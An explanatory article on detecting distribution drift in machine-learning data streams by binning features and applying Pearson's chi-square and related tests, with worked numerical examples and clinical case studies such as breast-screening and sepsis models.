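# Detecting distribution drift in data streams with histograms and chi-square tests

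## What distribution drift is and how counting in bins can reveal it

Distribution drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a machine-learning model receives. Developers train a model on one set of data and then run it on another, often for years. If the new data stops resembling the training data, the model can make errors without any visible fault. One of the simplest ways to detect drift is to divide the space of possible inputs into bins, count how many old and how many new data points fall into each, and test whether the two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain.

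Google built a breast-screening classifier that computes a score from the four X-ray images of a standard screen and recommends recalling the woman for further examination when the score passes a cut-off. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the cut-offs with data from 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024 without letting its output affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers there recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had wanted a gap of no more than two percentage points. They attributed the excess to several changes since 2016, including newer X-ray machines and a different mix of cases. Even in their older data, one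 newer machine model had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor.

The 2016 mammograms are the reference sample, a set of N points, usually from training time, that represents the expected distribution. The London mammograms are the current sample, a set of n points from deployment to compare with the reference sample. Each point is a list of d numbers, called features. For images, the features could be raw pixels or other values, such as the patient's age, the breast density, the machine's settings or the model's own score.

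Nobody could check the system's accuracy directly during those two weeks, because a cancer that a screen misses may take years to surface. For the part of the study that used old mammograms, the researchers followed women for 39 months to determine who had cancer. In London they watched the recall rate instead. This amounts to a two-bin histogram, with one bin for scores above the cut-off and one for scores below. Binned drift detectors use more bins and track several features at once.

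People usually work this way because the true answers, or labels, arrive late. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) separates detectors that track a model's errors, and so need labels, from those that compare the data themselves without labels. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels at the online retailer Trendyol come from events such as returned orders and moderators' approvals, and arrive slowly or never.

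### Two ways for the data to change

Write X for a point's features and y for its label, the answer the model should give (cancer or no cancer, say). Drift is a change in the joint distribution p(X, y), the probability of meeting those features together with that label. If p₀ is the distribution behind the reference sample and p₁ the one behind the current sample, drift means p₀(X, y) ≠ p₁(X, y). The joint distribution splits into two factors:

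p(X, y) = p(y | X) · p(X)

Either factor can change. When p(X) changes, different inputs arrive, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. This is called covariate shift or virtual drift. Khan and Sadaoui's example is a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. When p(y | X) changes, the right answer for a given input changes, which is called concept shift or real drift. Their example is a diagnostic model in use when a new strain of illness appears, so that the same symptoms now indicate a different disease.

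Both factors often change together, as happened in spring 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use to flag patients who may be developing sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case and found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which is a change in p(X) and could account for the higher share. But in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write that the pandemic also fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which is a change in p(y | X). The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April.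 Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures document the changed inputs but not how much the changed relationship mattered.

A test on unlabelled features can detect only changes in p(X). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that, without labels, one can detect virtual drift, or virtual and real drift together, but never real drift alone. If p(X) stays the same, then however much p(y | X) changes, any statistic computed from the features alone has the same distribution as it would with no drift, so the test raises an alarm just as often.

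The limit also affects how to interpret an alarm. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) describes a model that predicts whether customers will leave from their ages and recent page visits. A monitor on these features can detect that the customers have changed, but it cannot show whether the old relationship between the features and leaving still holds.

When labels do arrive, there are two easy remedies. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, suggest either treating the label as one more feature or splitting the points by label and testing each class separately. Adding the model's own prediction as a feature can't replace the label, because an unchanged model computes its prediction from X, so the prediction adds no information about the true labels beyond what X already provides.

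### The two-sample question

Two finite samples almost always differ a little, even when the same process generated both. The two-sample problem is to decide whether they differ by more than chance would produce. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that both samples come from the same distribution, p₀(X) = p₁(X). The alternative, H₁, is that the two distributions differ, in any way and by any amount.

A test computes a single number, the statistic, from the two samples and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. A Type I error is an alarm when nothing has changed. Its probability is the false positive rate, and the user chooses a target for it, α, commonly 0.05 or 0.01. A Type II error is a failure to raise an alarm when the distribution has changed. Power is the probability of detecting a real change, which is one minus the probability of a Type II error. Lowering the threshold increases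 power but also causes more false alarms. A test can have a single false positive rate, but its power depends on what changed, by how much, and the sizes of both samples. Saying that a detector "has 90% power" therefore means little without specifying the change.

Under H₀, the labels "reference" and "current" are arbitrary. If we pooled all the points, shuffled them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes, the new pair of samples would be just as probable as the original pair. Pullu and colleagues call this property exchangeability, and some tests find their thresholds by repeating this shuffle many times. Most drift detectors make the stronger assumption that the points are independent draws from a fixed distribution ("i.i.d." in the literature).

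### From points to counts

Two distributions over many features are hard to compare directly because their formulas are unknown. A partition avoids this problem by dividing the d-dimensional feature space into K bins so that every possible point belongs to exactly one bin. For any d, each point then reduces to a whole number from 1 to K, and each sample reduces to K counts.

Suppose a partition of women by age and breast density has four bins, that 1,000 reference women fall evenly among them, and that 200 current women arrive. (The figures are invented.) The counts form a contingency table with one row per sample:

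| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Current | 31 | 48 | 52 | 69 | 200 |

If each bin still has probability 1/4, each should receive about 50 of the 200 current women, give or take a standard deviation of roughly 6. Bins 2 and 3 are well within that. Bins 1 and 4 are each about three standard deviations out, which looks like drift: some probability seems to have moved from the first bin to the fourth. (The reference counts are themselves only a sample, and that widens the margin slightly.)

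Liu and colleagues describe binning as turning a multivariate two-sample problem into a question about multinomial distributions. A multinomial distribution describes the counts from rolling a loaded K-sided die n times. H₀ implies that both rows come from dice with the same loading, meaning that every bin has the same probability under p₀ as under p₁. Equal bin probabilities do not prove equal distributions, however, because points can move within a bin without changing its count.

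The die comparison assumes independent rolls, but real data points are often not independent. Suppose the 200 current points were four near-identical records from each of 50 women. The bin counts would then have a standard deviation of about 12 instead of 6, and a count of 31 would be unremarkable. A test designed for independent points would raise false alarms at a rate far above α. Kelly and colleagues report a related difficulty for detecting drift. The mix of women who came for screening varied markedly from week to week, so one week's women can be unrepresentative of the year's even if nothing lasting has changed.

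### The detector, part by part

Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *QuantTree*, find three ingredients in most change detectors: a model of the data under normal conditions, a statistic that measures how well new data fit the model, and a rule for deciding when the fit is too poor. In a binned detector the histogram of the reference sample is the model. The work then goes in this order:

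1. Divide the feature space into K bins with the help of the reference sample.
2. Count the reference points and the current points in each bin.
3. Compute a statistic from the table of counts. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up, over all the cells, the squared gap between observed and expected count divided by the expected count.
4. Compare the statistic with a threshold, chosen so that an alarm without drift has probability at most α.
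5. Take the next points from the stream and go back to the counting.

In *Concept Drift Detection*, a separate paper on data with missing values, Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020) follow the same sequence but point out a problem with the second step. A point with a missing feature may have no obvious bin. Replacing the missing value with a guess, such as the average of the known values, can put the point in the wrong bin, and enough wrong guesses will distort the counts. They therefore count such a point fractionally towards more than one bin.

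A monitor can wait for a fresh batch of n points each time, or it can keep a sliding window. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) describes the sliding version, which recounts the most recent points at every moment and raises the alarm the first time the statistic reaches the threshold. The reference can also stay fixed or move. Pullu and colleagues compared each stretch of one stream with a fixed set from before the drift, and in other streams they compared each window with the one just before it. A moving reference can miss a slow enough drift, because two neighbouring windows never look very different.

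This method builds on existing ideas. Karl Pearson published the chi-square test in 1900 to analyse counts in categories, without data streams in mind. Stream detectors grew out of industrial quality control, where engineers tracked one measurement at a time. Histograms were applied to streams with many features only later, largely because the number of bins in the usual regular grid grows exponentially with the number of features. Tree-shaped partitions eased that problem from 2006 onwards, and QuantTree is the best-known later example. *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams* (Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues, 2024) combines histograms derived from QuantTree's with a running average for online use.

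### Why the bins come first

One draws the bins before seeing the data to be tested, although drawing them afterwards, with boundaries where the two samples differ most, would seem to make the detector more sensitive.

Liu and colleagues give practical reasons against this. When somebody builds the detector, the current sample may be very small or may not exist yet, and on a fast stream new points can arrive faster than any procedure could redraw the bins. There is also a statistical reason. Any two samples differ somewhere by chance, so a procedure that searches for the boundaries with the largest gap will find a large gap whether or not anything has changed. The ordinary threshold does not account for that search. One could correct for it, for instance by repeating the search on shuffled data, but would have to do this again for every new batch. With fixed bins, the monitor stores only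 the boundaries and the K reference counts, and a count in bin 3 means the same thing this week as it did last month.

Whoever draws the bins must do so without knowing which way the data will move, so some changes will cross the boundaries and others will stay within a bin and go unnoticed. A new kind of input is the extreme case, because the reference sample doesn't show where its bin should be. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department, which runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, has a separate alert for this case. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department's team reviews the inputs weekly with histograms and tests that include chi-square, using limits taken from the development data, and that any scanner model not seen before triggers the separate alert. The team may revise the limits once an algorithm has performed adequately on the new kind of image.

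## Pearson's chi-square test on a table of bin counts

Once the bins are fixed, detecting drift means testing whether the proportions in two rows of counts differ by more than chance would explain. For a given α, the threshold of Pearson's test depends only on the number of bins, not on the distribution of the data.

Suppose 2,000 reference points fall evenly into five bins, and 200 current points then arrive. (The counts are invented, but Liu and colleagues used the same two sample sizes in their simulations.)

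| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Current | 52 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 200 |
| Total | 452 | 445 | 440 | 435 | 428 | 2,200 |

If nothing has changed, both rows share the same bin probabilities, and the best estimate of those comes from pooling the samples. Bin 1 holds 452 of the 2,200 points, or 20.5%, so about 20.5% of each row should be there. The expected count E of any cell is

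E = row total × column total / grand total

For bin 1 this gives 200 × 452 / 2,200 ≈ 41.1 current points and 410.9 reference points. Writing O for the observed count, Pearson's statistic is a sum over all 2K cells:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The division by E is there because a count of around 400 naturally fluctuates more than a count of around 40.

| Bin | Expected current count | Observed minus expected | Contribution to X² (both rows) | Standardised residual |
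|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.1 | +10.9 | 3.19 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 40.5 | +4.5 | 0.56 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 39.5 | −4.5 | 0.57 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 38.9 | −10.9 | 3.36 | −2.04 |

The contributions add up to 7.69 before rounding. The reference row has the same gaps with opposite signs, but its expected counts are ten times larger, so it contributes a tenth as much as the current row.

The threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can still vary once the totals are fixed. For a table with two rows, this is (2 − 1)(K − 1) = K − 1, which is 4 here because any four of the current counts determine the fifth and the whole reference row. A chi-square variable with 4 degrees of freedom exceeds 9.49 with probability 5%, so a statistic of 7.69 raises no alarm at α = 0.05. The p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large when nothing has changed,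 is about 0.10.

### Where the chi-square distribution comes from

A chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal variables. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, gives its mean as m and its variance as 2m. A bin count is the sum of many independent yes-or-no events, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly normal in a large sample. The K counts aren't independent, though, because they add up to a fixed total.

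This dependence costs exactly one degree of freedom. Benhamou and Melot (2018), in *Seven proofs of the Pearson Chi-squared independence test and its graphical interpretation*, prove it in seven ways, of which the projection argument is the easiest to picture. Take a single sample of n points with known bin probabilities p₁, …, p_K. Let C_k be the count in bin k and define

Z_k = (C_k − n·p_k) / √(n·p_k)

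Pearson's statistic is then the squared length of the vector (Z₁, …, Z_K). This vector is always perpendicular to (√p₁, …, √p_K), because Σ√p_k Z_k = (ΣC_k − n)/√n = 0. For large n, it behaves like K independent standard normals with their component along that direction removed. If we rotate the axes so that one points in that direction, the coordinate on that axis is zero and the other K − 1 behave like independent standard normals. Rotation does not change the vector's length, so the statistic behaves like a sum of K − 1 squared independent standard normals.

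With two bins, the terms (C − np)²/(np) and (C − np)²/(n(1 − p)) add up to (C − np)²/(np(1 − p)), which is the square of one standardised count.

In the two-sample table, the bin probabilities are unknown. Each row has K − 1 free counts, for a total of 2K − 2. Estimating the K − 1 free probabilities from the pooled data reduces this to K − 1 degrees of freedom. In *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test*, Gurvich and Naumova (2025) credit the correction of the degrees of freedom to Ronald Fisher's papers of 1922 and 1924, published more than twenty years after Pearson's.

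### Which bins moved

X² measures the overall disagreement without locating it. For that one needs residuals, the gaps between observed and expected counts in units of their own standard deviation. Gagunashvili, in *Comparison of weighted and unweighted histograms*, gives the usual formula. For the current count in bin k, with T_k the column total, it is

r_k = (C_k − E_k) / √( E_k · (1 − n/(N + n)) · (1 − T_k/(N + n)) )

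The two extra factors correct for the current points' influence on the expected count and for the fixed total. Without drift, each r_k is approximately standard normal. In the example, the count in bin 1 is about two standard deviations above its expected value, and the count in bin 5 is about two below.

A residual of −2.04 has a p-value of 0.04 on its own, but there are five residuals, and without drift the largest of five exceeds 2 in absolute value roughly one time in five. Press (2005), in *"What Is Better Than Chi-Square?" and Related Koans*, recommends requiring a p-value of α/K from the most discrepant bin. Here that is 0.01, which corresponds to a residual of about 2.58 in absolute value, and neither bin reaches it. Press also calculates that this single-bin test beats the chi-square test when fewer than about √K bins have changed, or about ten in a hundred. A change confined to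 a few bins adds a little to X², while all the unchanged bins add noise. One can also run both tests, each at α/2.

The residuals also fall steadily from bin 1 to bin 5, but X² does not depend on the order of the bins. If the bins are successive ranges of one feature, such as age, the test therefore loses useful information. The average bin number is 3.00 in the reference sample and 2.71 in the current one, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors (p = 0.006), so a test for a linear trend would have raised the alarm. The analyst would have to choose that test before seeing the trend, for the same reason that the bins are chosen before seeing the data.

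Porter (2008), in *Testing Consistency of Two Histograms*, measured how much the order of bins can matter. He simulated pairs of histograms with 100 ordered bins averaging one count each and added a bump to one histogram in each pair. At a 1% false positive rate, the chi-square test detected the largest bump in 34% of trials. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two histograms' running totals, detected it in 92%. When every bin had a large count, the chi-square test usually did better. Bins that divide a space with many features usually have no natural order, so the chi-square test loses less there by ignoring order.

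### The reference sample has errors too

There is a simpler version of the test, for one sample. It uses the reference proportions as if they were the true bin probabilities, so each bin in the example has an expected current count of exactly 40:

(12² + 5² + 0² + 5² + 12²) / 40 = 338 / 40 = 8.45

This is about 10% more than 7.69, and the p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The excess comes from ignoring the sampling error of the reference counts. Let R_k be the reference count in bin k. The one-sample test looks at the gap

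D_k = C_k − (n/N)·R_k

If bin k has probability p under both distributions, the current count has variance n·p(1 − p) and the reference count has variance N·p(1 − p). The samples are independent, so the variances add:

Var(D_k) = n·p(1 − p) + (n/N)²·N·p(1 − p) = n·p(1 − p)·(1 + n/N)

The one-sample formula accounts for only the first term, so its statistic is too large by a factor of about 1 + n/N, which is 1.1 here. Dividing 8.45 by 1.1 does give 7.68. The two-sample formula already includes this correction because its expected counts come from the pooled data.

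Whether the factor matters depends on the ratio of the sample sizes and, less obviously, on the number of bins. These are the false positive rates of the one-sample test at a nominal 5%, calculated from the chi-square distribution for samples large enough for it to apply:

| n/N | 5 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| 1/10 | 7.1% | 17% |
| 1/2 | 18% | 89% |
| 1 | 31% | over 99% |

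With 5 bins, the threshold is more than twice the statistic's average without drift (9.49 against 4), so a 10% inflation seldom pushes the statistic over it. With 100 bins, the threshold is only a quarter above the average (123.2 against 99), and the same 10% closes much of the gap. The one-sample test is useless for a monitor that compares each week with the week before, because n/N is near 1.

The factor still applies when the reference counts are equal, like the five 400s, because the reference row still has sampling error. Equal counts usually arise because somebody cut the range at the sample's own quantiles. This fixes the count in each bin, but the bin's true probability is not exactly 1/5. That probability varies from one reference sample to the next by about as much as the bin's share of the sample would have varied with fixed boundaries.

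### Large samples and small changes

When the distribution has changed, X² approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is the chi-square distribution shifted upwards and stretched. Let p_k and q_k be the true probabilities of bin k before and after the change, and let p̄_k be their average weighted by sample size. The size of the shift is the noncentrality parameter

λ = (N·n / (N + n)) · Σ (p_k − q_k)² / p̄_k

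When the distributions differ, the average of X² rises from K − 1 to K − 1 + λ. The sum in λ measures how much the distributions differ across the bins, and the factor in front, N·n/(N + n), measures how much data there is. Substituting the observed proportions into the formula for λ gives X². So if the example's current proportions were exactly the true ones, λ would be 7.69 and the test would have a power of only about 59%. Its failure to raise an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Doubling the current sample to 400 points raises λ to about 14 and the power to about 87%. Enlarging the reference sample helps much less, because N·n/(N + n) is already 182 in the example and can never exceed n, which is 200.

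The same formula shows why very large samples make almost any difference significant. Suppose one bin's probability rises from 20% to 20.2% and another's falls from 20% to 19.8%. The sum is about 0.00004. With samples of 2,000 and 200 points, λ is 0.007 and the test effectively cannot detect the change. With a million points in each sample, λ is 20 and an alarm is almost certain, though such a change would harm few models.

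If the proportions in a table stay fixed, X² grows in proportion to the counts. Gurvich and Naumova regard this as a flaw in the test. They give an example in which two groups divide 22 to 18 and 18 to 22, and X² is 0.8. Multiplying every count by 1,000 raises X² to 800. Since the proportions are the same in both tables, they conclude that the test can't verify whether rows are proportional. This criticism goes too far, because 80,000 people who divide in those ratios are far stronger evidence of a difference than 80 people. The example does show that the input must be raw counts, never percentages or counts in thousands, and that a p-value doesn't measure the size of a change.

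For that one needs an effect size. Cramér's V is a common choice, and for a table with two rows it is

V = √( X² / (N + n) )

V runs from 0 for proportional rows to 1 for rows with no bin in common. In the example by Gurvich and Naumova, it is 0.1 for both tables. For the five bins it is 0.059, and sampling noise alone would give about 0.04. A monitor could require both a p-value below α and a V above some minimum before raising an alarm. The user has to set that minimum from experience with the model.

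However, V depends on the ratio of the two sample sizes, which is a defect for this purpose. If the current sample had 2,000 points in the same proportions as before (26%, 22.5%, 20%, 17.5% and 14%), V would be 0.104 instead of 0.059, though the change is identical. A minimum V set for one window length is therefore wrong for another.

### How small the counts can be

The chi-square threshold relies on counts being roughly normally distributed, which a count that averages one or two is not. The usual rule is an expected count of at least 5 in every cell, though some authors require 10. Gurvich and Naumova find no mathematical justification for either number.

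Simulations support a more lenient rule, at least when only a few bins are sparse. Gagunashvili cites 1965 work on two-row tables by Lewontin and Felsenstein, who called a minimum expected count of 1 extremely conservative and found that 0.5 in the smallest bin was usually enough. Gagunashvili's own simulations used 20 bins and 10,000 pairs of histograms per setting, with 1, 2.5 or 5 as the smallest expected count. The statistic's distribution stayed close to the theoretical one in each setting. But even the smallest histograms had 200 points, an average of ten per bin.

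Porter tried a much harsher case in which all 100 bins averaged one count in each sample. The chi-square threshold was then far too high, and the test lost power. This is partly because about 14 of the 100 bins are empty in both samples and contribute nothing, so X² averages about 86 instead of 99.

Liu and colleagues state as a general matter that small samples make the test miss real changes but do not increase false alarms. Porter's result agrees with this, but his samples were equal in size, and drift detectors usually have a much larger reference sample. A formula from Press shows why that matters. Suppose a bin holds t points from the two samples together, and the current sample makes up a share r of all the points. Rearranged, the formula for the variance of the bin's contribution to X² is

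variance = 2 + ( 1/(r(1 − r)) − 6 ) / t

The chi-square approximation needs the variance of each bin's term to be 2. If t is the bin's combined count, equal samples give a variance of 2 − 2/t, which makes high values rarer and the test conservative. A reference sample ten times the size of the current one gives 2 + 6.1/t, which makes false alarms more frequent. The variance crosses 2 when the reference sample is about 3.7 times as large. At the ten-to-one ratio, the effect is slight for a bin with 50 reference and 5 current points (a variance of 2.11) and noticeable for one with 10 and 1 (2.55). So the claim that small counts don't harm the false positive rate fails when the reference sample is much larger than the current one, which is how people use these detectors. The harm is small as long as the rule of 5 holds.

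Liu and colleagues also require at least 50 observed points per bin. They credit this rule to a textbook by Box and colleagues and explain that the statistic is then close to normal. The number probably comes from a rule about degrees of freedom, not points. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) gives 50 degrees of freedom as the level from which a normal curve approximates the chi-square distribution reasonably well. A detector doesn't need that approximation, because software computes chi-square thresholds directly. Still, the 50-point rule happens to work in Liu and colleagues' simulations. Their algorithm applies it to the reference sample, and with 2,000 reference and 200 current points, a bin with 50 reference points has an expected current count of 5. With 100 current points the expected count would be only 2.5, so the number to check should be the expected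 count in the smaller row.

### Exact and permutation tests

When counts are too small, one can merge bins, which hides any movement between them, or replace the chi-square threshold. Fisher's exact test considers every table with the same row and column totals, computes the probability of each under H₀, and adds up the probabilities of those no more likely than the observed one. LibreTexts' *Chi square Test of Independence* recommends it when the total sample is 1,000 or smaller. The test can be hard to compute because there are so many tables. There are about 70 million ways to distribute 200 current points over five bins, and about 10²⁷ ways over twenty.

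A permutation test samples from these tables instead of listing them. It shuffles the 2,200 points between the two samples and recomputes X², for example 9,999 times. The p-value is the number of shuffles with an X² at least as large as the observed one, plus one, all divided by 10,000. If the points are exchangeable, the false positive rate is at most α however small the counts are. The test has to repeat the shuffling for each new batch, which QuantTree avoids by simulating its thresholds in advance.

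Simulating new tables from the estimated bin probabilities, instead of shuffling, can produce far too many false rejections. Porter averaged the two counts in each bin of his sparse histograms and generated new pairs of histograms from those averages. At a nominal 1% level, the test rejected 18.5% of the pairs that had no true difference. Any bin that is empty in both samples gets an estimated mean of zero and stays empty in every simulation, while other bins become empty by chance. As a result, about 28 bins in 100 are empty in the simulations instead of 14, and the simulated X² averages about 72 instead of 86, which makes an ordinary value look extreme. When Porter assumed a flat distribution, which was correct in this case, the rate fell to 1.2%. Shuffling avoids the problem because it leaves every column total unchanged.

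### The G-test and total variation

The G-test replaces squared gaps with a ratio of likelihoods. Its statistic is

G = 2 Σ O · ln(O / E)

over all cells, where an empty cell contributes zero. It has the same K − 1 degrees of freedom and the same threshold. When observed counts are close to expected ones, G and X² almost coincide, and in the five-bin example G is 7.80 against 7.69. They separate when a count is far from its expected value. *Information Divergence is more chi squared distributed than the chi squared statistics* (2012) passes on a guideline from T. Dunning, which is to prefer G if any bin holds more than twice its expected count. In Porter's sparse histograms, the G-test detected the largest bump in 67% of trials, against 34% for the chi-square test, with a slightly higher false positive rate (1.5% against 1.2%). With 100 counts per bin, the two performed essentially the same.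 For a detector that respects the rule of 5, the choice hardly matters.

Total variation is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows of proportions:

TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

The total variation distance for the five bins is 0.085, which means that moving 17 of the 200 current points to other bins would restore the reference proportions. Its definition, unlike that of V, does not depend on the ratio of the sample sizes. Sampling noise still inflates it, and without any drift it would average about 0.06 here. A new cluster of inputs in a formerly rare region stands out more in X² than in the total variation. Ten surplus points add 20 to the one-sample chi-square statistic in a bin with an expected count of 5 and only 1 in a bin with an expected count of 100, but they add the same amount to the total variation in both.

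Total variation has no standard threshold like 9.49, because its distribution without drift depends on the bin probabilities as well as K and the sample sizes. Liu and colleagues ran QuantTree with both total variation and Pearson's statistic. QuantTree's thresholds are simulated, so it can use either one.

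## How many bins to use and what a bin can hide

With more bins, a histogram can register finer differences between two samples, but the chi-square threshold rises and each count gets smaller. The five-bin example shows that this can decide the outcome. Its statistic of 7.69 stayed below the threshold of 9.49. Merging bins 1 and 2, and likewise bins 4 and 5, gives this table:

| | Bins 1–2 | Bin 3 | Bins 4–5 | Total |
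|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 800 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Current | 97 | 40 | 63 | 200 |

The statistic falls to 6.57. But three bins leave 2 degrees of freedom, so the threshold falls by more, to 5.99, and the test now raises an alarm on the same 200 points (p = 0.037). Merging the bins lowered the statistic only a little because bins 1 and 2 had both gained points, while bins 4 and 5 had both lost them.

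K, like the boundaries, has to be chosen in advance, because an analyst who tried both tables and kept the one with the alarm would have a false positive rate above α. Although only the three-bin table raised the alarm, its advantage is small. If the observed proportions were the true ones, the power would be about 63% with three bins and 59% with five.

Now suppose the same five current counts had come in a different order: 52, 28, 40, 45, 35. The five-bin statistic is still 7.69, but the merged counts are 80, 40 and 80, which match the reference proportions exactly, so the three-bin statistic is zero. If the current counts reflect the true proportions, the three-bin test raises alarms only at the rate α, however many points arrive.

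A formula covers both cases. Take two bins that each had probability p before the change, and let their probabilities change by a and b. For small changes, merging them lowers the sum in the noncentrality parameter λ by about

(a − b)² / 2p

Nothing is lost if both bins changed equally, and the loss is largest when one gained what the other lost.

### Signal and noise

Drift raises the mean of X² by λ, and without drift the statistic has a standard deviation of √(2(K − 1)), so a rough measure of how well a change stands out is

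λ / √(2(K − 1))

In the example, this ratio is 2.7 for five bins and 3.3 for three. Splitting bins never lowers λ, but it helps only if λ grows faster than the square root of K − 1.

Whether more bins help depends on the change. The table below compares two changes to one normally distributed feature, with 2,000 reference points, 200 current points, equally probable bins and α = 0.05. In the first, the mean shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation. For the second, we divide the range into 20 equally probable intervals, then raise the probability of each odd-numbered interval by a quarter and lower that of each even-numbered one by a quarter. A sensor that starts rounding its readings could cause a similar change. The two changes are equally large in the sense that with unlimited bins λ would be about 11.4 for both.

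| Bins | Share of the shift's λ captured | Power, shift | Power, alternating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 77% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 77% | 6% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 61% | 5% |
| 20 | 98% | 46% | 47% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 33% |

For the shift, using more than three bins lowers the power with almost no benefit, because a few wide bins already capture most of the change. For the alternating change, ten bins are useless and twenty are best. These powers come from the noncentral chi-square distribution. *Asymptotics for generalized chi-square goodness-of-fit tests* (Drost, 1988) compared it with exact calculations for 20 and 50 points and found it inadequate for moderate sample sizes. With 200 points the percentages are still only a rough guide, but the differences down the columns are large.

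Morales, Pardo and Vajda (2005), in *On the Optimal Number of Classes in the Pearson Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, recommend choosing the K that maximises almost the same ratio, with √K in the denominator. They also work out a case with smooth densities, where K equally probable bins miss c/K² of the total divergence D. Maximising (D − c/K²)/√K gives K = √(5c/D). At that point the bins capture four fifths of D, and the noise from adding more bins would outweigh the extra divergence captured. The formula does not include the sample size, so for a given change of this kind, more data is no reason to use more bins. It is hard to apply in practice because c and D depend on the change that the detector is supposed to discover.

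### Rules for choosing K

The best-known rule does make K grow with the sample. Mann and Wald (1942), in *On the choice of the number of class intervals*, considered one sample of n points and a fully known reference distribution, and divided the range into K equally probable bins with

K = 4 · (2(n − 1)² / c²)^(1/5)

Here c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. K grows as n^(2/5). In a drift detector, n is roughly the size of the current sample if the reference sample is much larger.

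The rule protects against the worst case. Here, the distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value below each point. With this K, the test has a power of at least one half against every distribution at a distance of 5/K − 4/K² or more. Any other K would give a power below one half against some of them. The power of one half was arbitrary, and *Choosing the Optimum Number of Classes in the Chi-Square Test* (Harrison, 1979) extended the method to other values.

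This protection makes the test less likely to detect ordinary changes. For 450 points, the sample size at which Mann and Wald consider their approximation satisfactory at the 5% level, the rule gives 43 bins and a distance of about 0.11. A normal feature is that far from its original distribution when its mean moves by 0.29 standard deviations. A test with 43 bins would detect this shift about 92% of the time, and one with five bins would detect it more than 99% of the time.

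Later work mostly recommended fewer bins. According to Zhou's *On the Choice of the Number of Classes* (2007), Williams found in 1950 that halving Mann and Wald's K loses little power. NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test* suggests starting with 2n^(2/5) bins, which is close to half of K, but warns that no method is clearly best. Zhou fitted a rule of about 2.8 + 1.23n^(2/5) to simulations with many pairs of distributions. For 200 points, Mann and Wald's rule gives 31 bins, NIST's gives 17 and Zhou's gives 13.

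The test usually had more power with Zhou's smaller K than with Mann and Wald's. In two of the exceptions, the reference distribution was uniform between 0 and 1 and some of the new data fell outside that range. More bins probably gave more power there because a surplus at the edge stands out more in a narrow end bin.

Theory supports that explanation. Kallenberg, Oosterhoff and Schriever studied, for large samples, when K should grow and when it should stay fixed: Kallenberg, Schriever and Oosterhoff (1985), in *The Number of Classes in Chi-Squared Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, found that a relatively large K gives the best power when the new distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. Quine and Robinson (1985), in *Efficiencies of Chi-Square and Likelihood Ratio Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, concluded that K should not be very large if one suitably restricts the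 changes under consideration. The dividing line depends on the ratio of the new density p₁ to the old density p₀, through the integral

∫ p₀(x) · (p₁(x)/p₀(x))^a dx

Morales and colleagues prove that a small fixed K is better in large samples if this integral is finite for some a above 4/3. If it is infinite for some a below 4/3, a growing K is better under some regularity conditions. The integral is finite for every a when a normal distribution shifts, but infinite for every a above 1 when a normal distribution changes to a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails.

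If you don't know which kind of change to expect, you can run a coarse test and a fine test together, each at α/2. In the example with 200 current points, running a 3-bin and a 20-bin test together would detect the shift at least 68% of the time and the alternating change at least 36% of the time. Both rates are lower than the better single test achieves for that change, but much higher than 6%.

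### Offset bins

Liu and colleagues give a name to bins in which gains and losses cancel. They compare two quantities for a bin S. The absolute variation adds up all the change inside it, whatever its sign:

AV(S) = ∫ₛ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)| dx

The probability variation is the net change, the only part that affects the bin's expected count:

PV(S) = | ∫ₛ p₀(x) dx − ∫ₛ p₁(x) dx |

S is an offset bin if AV(S) is larger than PV(S), and the difference between them is its offset margin.

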